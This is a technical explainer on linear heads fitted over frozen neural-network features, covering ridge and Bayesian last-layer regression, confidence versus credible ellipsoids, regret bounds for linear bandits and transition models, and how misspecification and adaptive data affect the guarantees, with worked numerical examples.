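# Linear models on frozen neural features and the guarantees they can carry

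## What is a linear model on frozen neural features?

Each layer of a neural network transforms the output of the layer before it. In most networks, the last layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network can be split into two parts just before that step. The first part, the *feature map* φ, turns an input x (an image, a sentence, the position and speed of a robot) into a vector of d numbers, its *features*. The second part, the *head*, is a weight vector θ, and the prediction is the weighted sum θ·φ(x). The features are *frozen* if the weights inside φ stay fixed while θ is fitted. Fitting θ is then ordinary linear regression with φ(x) in place of the raw input.

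A *neural-linear model* is a network whose head is fitted by linear or Bayesian linear regression, whether or not the features are retrained later. A *Bayesian last layer* is a neural-linear model that keeps a probability distribution over the head's weights and treats everything below the head as certain. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) describes this restriction to the last layer as a common approach, attractive because it saves computation.

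A second attraction of linear models is that one can compute from the data a set of weight vectors that contains the true one with a stated probability. The size of that set depends on the *feature dimension* d, not on the number of possible inputs.

### Counting features instead of states

The simplest guarantee for a learning system treats every situation separately. Suppose an agent moves among S states and has A actions in each. It keeps a table with one row per state-action pair, which records how often it has tried that pair and an error bar that shrinks as the count grows. Trying one pair doesn't shrink the error bar for any other. If the states are black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, about 10³⁰, and nearly every row would stay empty.

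A better algorithm cannot reduce worst-case regret below a certain level unless it assumes more about the environment. *Regret* is the total reward an algorithm loses compared with always choosing the best action. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) proved in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that, with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the worst-case regret of any algorithm grows at least in proportion to √(H³SAT). Their proof uses an environment designed to be hard to learn. The agent may wait for a while, and then walks down a tree of states to one of many leaves. From every leaf it reaches a rewarding state with probability one half, except that one action, at one leaf, at one moment, makes the reward slightly more likely. Trying one combination of action, leaf and moment reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to search through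 all of them.

Linear structure gives a regret bound that doesn't depend on S or A. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2019) assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. It gives an algorithm whose regret grows no faster than √(d³H³T), up to constants and logarithms, where T now counts single steps. All inputs share the same few unknown weights, so experience in one state narrows the predictions for states the agent has never seen.

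The table is a special case of this model in which every state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, so d equals S·A. With that value of d, the bound of Jin and colleagues is worse than the bounds for tables. The gain therefore comes entirely from assuming that a short list of features is enough, and much of the difficulty with neural features is defending that assumption.

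### The estimate and the matrix V

Take t observations, each with an input xₛ and an outcome yₛ, and write φₛ for φ(xₛ). *Ridge regression* chooses the θ that minimises

Σₛ (yₛ − θ·φₛ)² + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second, with λ greater than zero, pulls the weights towards zero and keeps the problem solvable even when there are fewer observations than features. The minimum has a closed form:

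V = λI + Σₛ φₛφₛᵀ

θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σₛ φₛyₛ

Here I is the identity matrix and each φₛφₛᵀ is a d-by-d matrix. V is a running record of the directions in feature space that the data have covered. For a new input with features φ, the uncertainty of the prediction θ̂·φ is proportional to √(φᵀV⁻¹φ), which we can call the prediction's width.

*Bayesian linear regression* also leads to the matrix V. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over θ chosen before seeing any data. Here the prior is normal, with mean zero and variance σ²/λ for each weight. If the noise in the outcomes is also normal, with variance σ², then the posterior, the distribution over θ given the data, is normal with mean θ̂ and covariance σ²V⁻¹. The next outcome has predicted variance σ²(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ), where the 1 accounts for noise and φᵀV⁻¹φ for uncertainty about θ. *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian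 Regression* (Harrison, Sharma and Pavone, 2018) gives more general formulas that allow any prior mean, any positive definite matrix in place of λI, and several outputs at once, with ridge regression as a special case.

A two-feature example with λ = 1 shows what V does. Before any data, V is the identity and the width is 1 for every feature vector of length 1. Nine observations then arrive, all with features (1, 0). Each adds 1 to only the top left entry of V, so V becomes diagonal with entries 10 and 1. If the nine outcomes average 2, the estimate θ̂ is (1.8, 0). The first weight is slightly below 2 because λ pulls it towards zero, and the second stays at 0 because the observations give no information about it. Then a single observation with features (0, 1) follows.

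| Features of a new input | Width before any data | After nine observations of (1, 0) | After one more, of (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The nine observations don't change the width for (0, 1). For the mixed input in the last row, a tenth observation of (1, 0) would have barely changed the width, while one observation of (0, 1) reduces it from 0.74 to 0.55. Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀV⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples in the direction φ. After the first nine observations, this number is 10 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), because the penalty λ counts as one sample in each direction.

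V does not depend on the outcomes yₛ, so the intervals narrow by the same amount whether or not the outcomes fit a linear model. Some versions estimate the noise variance σ² from the data, so that a bad fit widens all the intervals by the same factor, but this does not show where the model is wrong. The width also depends on an input x only through φ(x), so an input unlike any in the data still gets a narrow interval if the network maps it to features close to theirs.

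### What the interval means, and what it assumes

These formulas give two kinds of set that are easy to confuse, because both are ellipsoids around θ̂ with the same shape, which V determines. A *confidence set* contains the true weights with a stated probability, say 95%, over repetitions of the data, whatever the true weights are (within stated limits on their size and on the noise). A *credible set* holds 95% of the posterior probability. It shows where the weights probably are given this particular data set, which is a more natural thing to ask, but it is only as good as the prior and the noise model. The two sets also have different radii, and the radius of a confidence set takes some work to derive.

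*Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures* (2023) compared credible intervals with confidence bounds on artificial linear functions, where the truth is known. With a suitable prior, the credible interval was slightly tighter than the confidence bounds. With a wrong prior, the confidence bounds became looser, while the credible interval missed the true function. Missing the true function is much worse for a safety argument, because users can at least see when an interval is loose.

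Neither kind of set is very informative unless the head can represent the true function. *Realizability* is the assumption that some θ reproduces the true function exactly on the given features. Zahavy and Mannor (2019) adopt it in *Neural Linear Bandits* because it is standard in the bandit literature, but concede that it is quite strong and may not be realistic. In its defence, they note that neural networks can approximate very general functions, so learned features may satisfy the assumption even where the raw inputs do not.

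*Misspecification*, written ε, measures how far realizability fails. It is the largest error the best possible head makes on any input. Suppose the true function is x² for x between −1 and 1, and the features are only 1 and x. The best head predicts the constant one half, and ε is one half. More data will not reduce that error, but the interval width keeps shrinking as V grows, so the model ends up with very narrow intervals around wrong values.

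### Two settings: bandits and transition models

Much of the theory concerns a *contextual bandit*. In each round, the algorithm receives a context, chooses one of several actions, and observes only that action's reward. For example, a news site that shows each reader one article can record whether the reader clicks on it, but not whether they would have clicked on another. In the linear version, the expected reward of an action is a linear function of the features, with either one head per action or a single head on joint features of the context and action. Regret is the difference between the expected rewards of the best action and the chosen action, summed over T rounds. If regret grows like √T, the average regret per round goes to zero.

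Here, uncertainty helps determine which action is taken. An optimistic algorithm adds a multiple of the width to each estimate and takes the action with the highest total, so it tries actions that look good or are poorly known. *Thompson sampling* draws one θ at random from the posterior and takes the action that would be best if that θ were true. With both methods, each choice depends on earlier outcomes, so the observations are not independent and the data are harder to analyse. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) constructs confidence sets for least squares that allow for this dependence and hold in all rounds at once.

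The other setting is a *transition model*, which predicts a system's next state from its present state and the action taken. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, write it as

x′ = Wφ(x, u) + noise

where x is the state, u the control input, x′ the next state and W an unknown matrix. Each row of W is a head that predicts one coordinate of the next state, and all the rows share the same features and therefore the same V. The motion itself may be highly nonlinear in x and u, since only the dependence on W has to be linear. If φ simply lists the state and the control, the model reduces to the classical linear systems of control theory. Regret now means the extra cost of controlling the system without knowing W in advance, and the bound that Kakade and colleagues prove grows with the number of features and the number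 of state coordinates.

In the linear model of Jin and colleagues, by contrast, the *probability* of each next state is linear in the features, so the model also covers systems with discrete states. In both models, an action affects more than the next reward, which makes the problem harder than a bandit problem. Naively applying bandit algorithms to the model of Jin and colleagues gives regret that grows exponentially with episode length.

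### A short history

Researchers have applied Bayesian inference to only the last layer of a network since at least 2008. Later work usually cites the version in *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (Snoek, Rippel and colleagues, 2015). Bayesian optimization searches for the minimum of a function that takes a lot of time or computation to evaluate, such as the error of a large model as a function of its training settings. A faster substitute model predicts the value at untried settings, along with an uncertainty, and the search uses both to choose what to try next. The substitute was usually a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of evaluations. Snoek and colleagues instead trained a small network, with three hidden layers of about 50 units each, in the normal way and then replaced its output layer with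 a Bayesian linear regression. The computing time then grew linearly with the number of evaluations and cubically only with the number of features.

Their uncertainty estimates depended heavily on φ. With rectified linear units, the standard building block of deep networks, the same regression produced enormous uncertainty estimates, and the search explored far too much. They chose the bounded tanh function instead because it gave realistic estimates.

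Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, applied the construction to contextual bandits under the name Neural Linear, and found it robust and easy to tune in a comparison with many other approximate Bayesian methods. In the same year, Harrison and colleagues applied it to robotics. They learned the features beforehand from a family of related systems and adapted only the head to the current system. The idea is still in use. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) includes neural-linear methods in its benchmark, and a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, lists last-layer and single-pass methods among its five main families. A recent variant trains the network and the distribution over the head together. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) describes this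 variant as a deterministic trunk that produces the features, followed by a Bayesian linear readout.

### Fixed, frozen or retrained

These systems differ in when φ stops changing, and the available guarantees depend heavily on that.

In the simplest case, φ is fixed before any data is collected. An engineer writes the features down from knowledge of the system, as Kakade and colleagues in effect assume, or draws them at random. *Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures* tuned a classifier's settings using features from a neural layer with 20 outputs and random, untrained weights. Features fixed in advance cannot depend on the noise in the data, so the theory of linear regression applies to them unchanged if realizability holds.

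More often, researchers train the network first and then freeze it. Harrison and colleagues train the features on earlier data sets, then use the observations that arrive in operation to update only the head. Given φ, the regression can be treated as if the features had been specified in advance, but φ may not suit the new task. Snoek and colleagues train the network and fit the head on the same evaluations, so their features have already adapted to the noise in those outcomes. The formula for V does not account for this adaptation.

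In the last arrangement, the network keeps training while data arrive. Riquelme and colleagues update the head after every observation but the network only occasionally. After each retraining, they pass all the stored inputs through the new network and recompute the regression. Zahavy and Mannor point out that this conflicts with the theory, because linear bandit algorithms assume fixed features and here the features change with every optimization step. Recomputing the regression also requires storing all the data, and performance fell markedly when Riquelme and colleagues limited the memory. Retraining can be very frequent. In a bandit experiment in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026), the network takes 100 training steps for every 20 interactions, so the features change 80,000 times in a run of 16,000 interactions. By default, the method rebuilds the posterior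 after each change.

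## What is guaranteed when the features are fixed and exact?

The best case for a guarantee is a feature map φ that never changes, with a head that can reproduce the true function exactly. The outcomes then follow

yₛ = θ*·φₛ + ηₛ

where θ* is the true weight vector and ηₛ is noise. For this case Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011), proved that θ* lies in a certain ellipsoid around the ridge estimate θ̂ with probability at least 1 − δ. The ellipsoid contains every θ for which

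√((θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂)) ≤ β

β = σ√(2 log(1/δ) + log(det V / det λI)) + √λ·S

Here det V is the determinant of V, the product of its eigenvalues, which grows as the data cover more directions. S is an upper bound on the length of θ*, and σ is an upper bound on the scale of the noise. The noise must be *sub-Gaussian*, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any zero-mean noise confined to an interval of length 2σ qualifies. The user has to supply both σ and S, and the guarantee does not hold if either is too small.

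With δ = 0.05, the ellipsoid contains θ* from the first observation to the last in at least 95% of runs, however long they are. A user can therefore check the intervals at any time and decide whether to stop the experiment based on what they show. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary 95% interval.

### Two conditions on the features

The proof begins by putting the model for yₛ into the formula for θ̂:

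θ̂ − θ* = V⁻¹ Σₛ φₛηₛ − λV⁻¹θ*

This step uses the first condition on the features, that one θ* fits every observation. If even the best head were wrong on some inputs, there would be a third term, which more data would not necessarily average out. The last term above comes from the ridge penalty, which shrinks the estimate towards zero, and it adds at most √λ·S to β. The remaining step is to bound the accumulated noise, Z = Σₛ φₛηₛ.

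Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues do this with an argument that amounts to a betting game. Fix a direction ν and imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and after t observations has

exp(Σₛ [(ν·φₛ)ηₛ/σ − ½(ν·φₛ)²])

Each observation multiplies the wealth by one factor. If φₛ is already settled when the noise ηₛ arrives, the sub-Gaussian condition implies that the expected factor is at most 1. The game is therefore fair or unfavourable, and in such a game the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The word "ever" is what makes the ellipsoid valid at all times at once. Since nobody knows in advance which ν to bet on, the proof averages the wealth over a normal distribution of directions. The average is

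√(det λI / det V) · exp(ZᵀV⁻¹Z / 2σ²)

Requiring this to stay below 1/δ and solving for the size of Z gives the first term of β. The log-determinant appears because the direction is unknown.

The second condition is thus that each feature vector is *predictable*, meaning that it may depend on the past but not on the noise in its own outcome. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) restates the bound for feature vectors φₛ and uses predictability at the same step. Under this condition, the inputs need not come from any distribution, and an algorithm can choose each one based on all earlier outcomes. According to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, several earlier papers on linear bandits contained errors because they overlooked this dependence.

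Predictability rules out features that depend on the noise in the outcomes they are used to explain. In an extreme case, the true weight is zero, and the only feature equals +1 when the noise is positive and −1 when it is negative. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the estimated weight converges to about 0.8σ, and the interval shrinks around that wrong value as data accumulate. Training a network and fitting its head on the same outcomes can produce a milder form of this error.

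### An interval for every prediction

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the ellipsoid into a statement about predictions. For every feature vector φ,

|θ̂·φ − θ*·φ| ≤ β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ)

The half-width of the interval is therefore β times the width √(φᵀV⁻¹φ). The interval is for the expected outcome, and a single new outcome will also vary around that expectation because of noise.

The inequality does not depend on the size of the state space. It holds for all inputs simultaneously, even infinitely many, because it follows from a single fact about θ*. In a transition model, dividing δ among the coordinates of the next state makes the ellipsoids for all the heads hold simultaneously. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) uses sets of this kind for robots when the length of a task isn't known in advance, so the intervals must stay valid throughout.

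How tight are these intervals? Take σ = 0.1, λ = 1, S = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 observations, with feature vectors of length 1 spread evenly over all d directions. V is then (1 + 10,000/d) times the identity. With 64 features, that factor is about 157 and the log-determinant is 64·log 157, or about 324. This gives

β ≈ 0.1·√(6 + 324) + 1 ≈ 2.8

The width is 1/√157, or about 0.08, so the half-width is about 0.22. With 512 features, β is about 4.9 and the half-width is about 1.1. An interval that wide is nearly useless, because θ* and φ both have length at most 1, so the true value must already lie between −1 and 1. In a direction where there are no data, the width is 1 and the half-width is β.

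Adding features increases the half-width both by enlarging β and by leaving fewer observations for each direction. Reducing the half-width to 0.1 takes about 62,000 observations with 64 features and about 3 million, almost fifty times as many, with 512.

### Effective dimension

An even spread is the worst case for β. The log-determinant is a sum over directions,

log(det V / det λI) = Σᵢ log(1 + μᵢ/λ)

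where μᵢ, an eigenvalue of Σₛ φₛφₛᵀ, is the total squared feature length that the data have put into direction i. A direction that the data hardly use adds almost nothing. Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, convert this quantity into an effective dimension by dividing it by the logarithm of the amount of data. For a linear head with T observations, that gives

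effective dimension = log(det V / det λI) / log(1 + T/λ)

If the feature vectors have length at most 1, the result never exceeds d. Zhou and colleagues define it using a kernel matrix over all available actions, including those the algorithm did not take, but the determinant works the same way.

Suppose the 512 features in the example are strongly correlated, so that 20 directions account for 99% of the squared length and the other 492 share the remaining 1%.

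| Features | Log-determinant | Effective dimension | β | Half-width for a typical input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, spread evenly | 324 | 35 | 2.8 | 0.22 |
| 512, spread evenly | 1,547 | 168 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 512, with 99% in 20 directions | 215 | 23 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The correlated 512 features do almost as well as 64 evenly spread ones, but only for inputs that resemble the data. The half-width is about 2.3 for an input along one of the 492 minor directions. In the table, 64 fully used directions have an effective dimension of 35, so effective dimension is not a literal count. It is still useful in practice because anyone can compute it from the features alone, before seeing any outcomes.

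Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, work with the maximal information gain, which is the largest log-determinant that any choice of inputs can produce. It grows only like d log T for d linear features, but it can grow like a power of T for kernels with infinitely many features. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* that the effective dimension of the neural tangent kernel can be as large as the number of rounds times the number of actions.

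### Regret of order d√T

In a bandit problem, the optimistic algorithm of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues adds β times the width to each action's predicted reward and takes the action with the highest total. As long as the ellipsoid contains θ*, that total is at least the true expected reward of the best action. The algorithm's loss in a round is therefore at most the difference between the total for the action it took and that action's true expected reward, which is at most 2β times the action's width.

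Large losses are thus possible only where the width is large, and taking such an action shrinks the width. The determinant keeps the accounts, because each observation multiplies det V by exactly 1 + width². It follows that the squared widths, each capped at 1, add up to no more than twice the log-determinant. With expected rewards between −1 and 1 and β at least 1, this leads to

regret ≤ 2β√(2T log(det V / det λI))

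Up to logarithmic factors, β and the square root of the log-determinant are both of order √d, so the regret bound is of order d√T. The bound does not depend on the number of actions, which may be infinite, and the set of actions may change from round to round.

The regret bound has a good rate in T but large constants. In the example with 64 features, it allows an average loss of up to 1.4 per round after 10,000 rounds and about 0.25 after a million, where the largest possible loss is 2. Actual regret can be much lower, because the bound covers the least favourable sequence of actions. If the best action is always better than the second best by some fixed margin, regret grows much more slowly, roughly like the squared logarithm of T.

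When the number of actions K in each round is limited, Chu, Li and colleagues (2011) proved a bound of order √(dT) in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, which saves a factor of √d. K enters the bound only through logarithms, and they also proved a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors. Hu and Simchi-Levi describe how the corresponding kernel algorithms make this saving by collecting data in stages or batches, which limits the dependence between inputs and noise so that the smaller intervals for non-adaptive data apply.

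### When is a credible ellipsoid large enough?

Credible and confidence ellipsoids differ only in the number that multiplies the width. In the example with 64 features, the options are as follows.

| Set | Multiplier | Half-width | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% credible interval | 0.20 | 0.016 | one prediction at one time |
| 95% credible ellipsoid | 0.91 | 0.073 | all predictions at one time |
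| 95% confidence ellipsoid | 2.8 | 0.22 | all predictions at all times, for any θ* of length at most 1 and any predictable features |

Much of the fourteenfold gap between the first and last rows comes from the last row's stronger guarantee. The prior, which here gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, also matters. If the data have no component along a direction in which the true weight is 0.5, the 95% credible interval there is still 0 ± 0.2, which excludes the true weight. The confidence interval, 0 ± 2.8, includes it but is too wide to be useful.

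With enough data in every direction, the prior has little effect on the posterior. For independent observations and a fixed number of features, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the least-squares estimate, where classical confidence intervals are also centred (the *Bernstein–von Mises theorem*). Credible sets are then also valid confidence sets, if the data are examined only once.

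*Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* (Du, Nair and Janson, 2025) extends the theorem to inputs that depend on earlier outcomes. The rule that selects the inputs does not involve θ, so it cancels out of the posterior, and Bayesian formulas need no correction. The posterior still approaches the classical normal distribution if data accumulate fast enough in the least-observed direction. But the classical interval may be wrong when the data are adaptive, in which case the credible interval is wrong too.

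The deciding condition is called *stability*. It holds if V follows the same path every time someone repeats the experiment, apart from random fluctuations that become negligible. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) shows how a very simple problem can violate it. The simulation used a bandit with two equally good actions and an algorithm that usually takes the action with the better record and explores 10% of the time. Over 5,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each, the distribution of the share of rounds that went to a given action had two peaks, because the algorithm tended to favour one action or the other. The estimation errors were far from normally distributed. A natural explanation is that an action with bad luck early on gets few further trials, so its low estimate goes uncorrected, while an action with good luck gets the trials that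 would correct its high estimate.

Du and colleagues measured the effect on credible intervals, using Thompson sampling with two actions and two batches of 10,000 observations. The 95% credible interval for the difference between the two actions had the right coverage except when the true difference was close to zero. There, it covered the true difference too often for some values and too rarely for others. A credible interval guarantees the right coverage only on average over the prior, so these errors must roughly cancel in that average. Du and colleagues warn practitioners not to treat either the Bayesian or the classical interval as a valid confidence interval for adaptive data.

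The same difficulty arises in transition models even if nobody chooses the inputs adaptively, because each state contains the noise of the previous step and becomes part of the next input. The classic example of instability, which Khamaru and colleagues take from Lai and Wei (1982), is a time series in which each value equals the previous one plus noise.

In the worst case, the shortfall is about as large as the extra radius of the confidence ellipsoid. *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* (Lattimore, 2023) proves, for a continuous-time version of the problem, that the radius cannot be improved in general. Hu and Simchi-Levi proved the same in discrete time for a kernel with infinitely many features. Their proof uses a rule that chooses each input based on the earlier noise, so that errors add up instead of cancelling. With probability at least 6/11, the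 error at a point fixed in advance then reaches the full radius times the width, up to a constant. When inputs are chosen independently of the noise, a radius that grows only logarithmically is enough under suitable conditions. The rule in the proof needs the true function to compute the noise, so ordinary algorithms may never come close to this worst case, but a guarantee that covers every way of choosing inputs cannot use a much smaller radius.

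The small radius of the credible set also affects Thompson sampling, which explores by drawing heads from the posterior. *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020) gives examples in which the unmodified algorithm loses a constant amount per round for a time exponential in d because its prior or noise model is wrong. Some of these failures occur even when the real noise is smaller than the algorithm assumes. The general proofs therefore use a posterior variance inflated by a factor of about d, which raises the regret bound to order d√(dT). *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same rate by raising the likelihood to a power proportional to 1/d, which gives each observation only a fraction of its usual weight.

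Inflation can also make classical intervals valid for large samples, though Thompson sampling then explores more. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) proves that, in bandits with a finite list of actions, Thompson sampling becomes stable, and the intervals therefore valid, if the inflation factor grows without limit but more slowly than T/(log T)². Khamaru and colleagues instead leave the data collection unchanged and correct the least-squares estimate afterwards, using predictable weights. Their intervals are valid under weaker conditions than stability, but only in the limit of many observations for a fixed number of features, whereas the confidence ellipsoid holds for any amount of data.

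## How much does a known approximation error cost?

Few real systems satisfy realizability exactly. A weaker assumption is that the misspecification is at most a known bound ε, perhaps taken from the tolerances of a physical model. As with σ and S, the guarantee does not hold if ε is set too small. Under this assumption, intervals of the same kind stay valid only if they widen by much more than ε.

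### From ε to ε√d

Let θ* now be the weights of the best head, and let Δₛ be its error on observation s:

yₛ = θ*·φₛ + Δₛ + ηₛ, with |Δₛ| ≤ ε

Putting this into the formula for θ̂ gives

θ̂ − θ* = V⁻¹ Σₛ φₛηₛ − λV⁻¹θ* + V⁻¹ Σₛ φₛΔₛ

The first two terms are the same as in the exact case, and together they contribute at most β to the radius. The third term is a bias. It may not average out, because Δₛ is a fixed function of the input and can have the same sign as a feature on every observation.

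To bound the bias, stack the feature vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ and the errors Δₛ as a vector Δ. The third term then adds at most √(ΔᵀΦV⁻¹ΦᵀΔ) to the radius. No eigenvalue of ΦV⁻¹Φᵀ exceeds 1, so this is at most the length of Δ, which for n observations is at most ε√n. With the same probability as before, the true function therefore lies, for every input, within

(β + ε√n)·√(φᵀV⁻¹φ) + ε

of the prediction, where the last ε is the best head's own error on that input.

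The bound depends on how the errors are added up. *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Partially Observed Actions* (2026) uses the ε√n bound for an algorithm that freezes its features for one period at a time. It compares this with the more obvious approach of bounding each error separately, which gives ε√(2nΓ), where Γ is the log-determinant. This second bound is larger by a factor of order √d.

In the running example, with 64 features, 10,000 evenly spread observations and ε = 0.01, the radius grows by 0.01 × 100 = 1.0, from 2.8 to 3.8. The cruder bound would add 25. The half-width is the radius times the width, which is 0.08 here, so it grows from 0.22 to 0.30. With d features and n evenly spread observations, the width is about √(d/n), so the bias adds about ε√n·√(d/n) = ε√d to the half-width. This doesn't depend on n, so more data will not reduce it. After a million observations, the noise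 and the ridge penalty account for only 0.03 of the half-width, but the bias still accounts for 0.08.

The bias can be much larger in directions that the data cover poorly. If the squared components of the observed features along a direction sum to μ, the bias along it can reach ε√(nμ)/(μ + λ). For the example, with λ = 1, this gives the following.

| Typical component of an observation along the direction | μ | Largest possible bias | Half-width added by ε√n |
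|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (even spread) | 156 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the third row, every observation has a component of 0.01 along the direction, and the best head's error on it may also be 0.01. Such errors are indistinguishable from a weight of 1 on that direction. The ridge penalty halves the weight, which leaves an error of 0.5, fifty times ε. The last row has no data along the direction and therefore no bias, although the simple bound adds the most there.

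Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, use a sharper term in place of ε√n times the width:

ε Σₛ |φᵀV⁻¹φₛ|

This is the largest bias that errors of size ε can cause at the input with features φ, and a user who knows ε can compute it from the features alone. It depends on how the features overlap. If each observation activates only one of the 64 features, the bias along a single feature stays below ε, because errors in one direction don't affect the others. If the feature vectors point in random directions, the largest bias is about 0.06. For the 512 correlated features in the earlier example, the bias is at most about 0.045 along each of the 20 main directions and can reach 0.37 along each of the others.

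### One good action among many

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that no method, including least squares, can avoid the factor √d in general. They proved that unless the approximation error is below a hard threshold, an agent may need exponentially many trials to find a nearly optimal policy, even when its features approximate the relevant functions well. Lattimore and colleagues restate the argument for a noiseless bandit, in which the learner queries actions one at a time and sees their exact rewards.

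The argument relies on a fact about high-dimensional space. At most d vectors can be exactly orthogonal in d dimensions, but exponentially many can be nearly orthogonal. Give each of k actions a feature vector of length 1, such that the inner product of any two is at most ε/δ in size. One action has reward δ and all the others have reward 0. If θ equals δ times the feature vector of the good action, the head predicts exactly δ for that action and at most ε in size for every other. The features therefore meet the assumption whichever action is the good one. But every query of another action returns 0 and rules out only that action, so the learner needs (k + 1)/2 queries on average. Since k can grow exponentially with d, finding an action less than δ below the best can take at least

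½·exp((d − 1)ε² / 8δ²)

queries in expectation.

| Features | Queries needed for a gap of 2ε | Queries needed for a gap of 4ε |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 1 |
| 512 | 4.3 million | 27 |
| 2,048 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 million |

The bound is almost trivial for 64 features but prohibitive for 2,048, so the danger is specific to wide feature layers. The bound also weakens quickly as the allowed gap grows, and it disappears once the gap is around ε√d.

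Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, replied the following month that the features in this example are uninformative, even though they permit an accurate approximation in some sense. They compared the result with earlier theorems based on the *eluder dimension*, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which no reward can be reliably predicted from the earlier ones. Those theorems show that similar problems are tractable, but they don't contradict the result because the example violates their assumptions.

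This objection affects how we interpret the lower bound, but the bound still holds. Features a network has learned from related data probably carry more information than nearly orthogonal vectors. But ε does not show whether they do, so a guarantee that rests only on ε must also cover uninformative features. Lattimore and colleagues note that such features are not unusual, since drawing vectors at random from the unit sphere produces them with reasonable probability.

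### Choosing which actions to query

The same paper proves that a learner who accepts a gap of order ε√d needs few queries, however many actions there are. About 4d log log d + 16 queries are enough to find an action within

2ε(1 + √(2d))

of the best. With 64 features and ε = 0.01, that means about 381 queries and a gap of 0.25.

*Optimal experimental design* aims to choose the queries so that no direction is poorly covered. Let ρ assign a share of the data to each action, and let G be the average of φφᵀ under those shares. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some ρ makes φᵀG⁻¹φ at most d for every action. A bound of 2d can be achieved with only 4d log log d + 16 different actions. The optimal design uses actions whose feature vectors lie on the surface of the smallest ellipsoid centred at zero that contains every feature vector.

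The learner queries each of these actions once and fits θ̂ by least squares, with the shares as weights. For an action with features b, the bias is then at most

ε Σₐ ρ(a)|bᵀG⁻¹a| ≤ ε√(Σₐ ρ(a)(bᵀG⁻¹a)²) = ε√(bᵀG⁻¹b) ≤ ε√(2d)

where a runs over the feature vectors in the design. The first inequality holds because an average never exceeds the root mean square. Adding the best head's own error of ε gives a prediction error of at most ε(1 + √(2d)). The learner takes the action with the highest prediction. In the worst case, that prediction is too high and the prediction for the best action is too low, so the gap is at most twice the prediction error.

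Keeping the number of queries small takes a lot of computation. Finding the design requires examining the features of all k actions, which takes on the order of kd² steps. In a decision process with many states, the computing time depends on the number of states even though the number of samples doesn't.

For particular features, Lattimore and colleagues also define a measure of how far errors can grow. It concerns the heads whose predictions on q queried actions are all at most 1 in size. The measure, λ_q, is the largest prediction such a head can make on any action, when the q actions are chosen to keep that value as small as possible. No method can guarantee an error below ε(1 + λ_q) from q queries, and one method comes within a factor of two of that. Finding the best set of queries may be hard, but the corresponding value for a given set can be computed from the features by solving one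 linear programme per action. This helps check whether the √d factor is a concern for those features.

### Regret that grows with every round

For noisy rewards, Lattimore and colleagues repeat the design in stages. In each stage, the algorithm computes a near-optimal design for the remaining actions, takes them in the proportions that the design prescribes, and drops those with clearly lower estimates. It then doubles the amount of data for the next stage. Over n rounds with k actions, the regret is at most a constant times

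√(dn log(nk)) + εn√d log n

The first term is the usual regret from learning. The second grows at least in proportion to n, so the algorithm may keep losing about ε√d per round indefinitely. The factor log n arises because the algorithm may drop the best remaining action in every stage and keep one that is slightly worse. An algorithm that knows ε can remove this factor by dropping actions more cautiously. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term overtakes the first after 1/ε² rounds, or 10,000 in the example.

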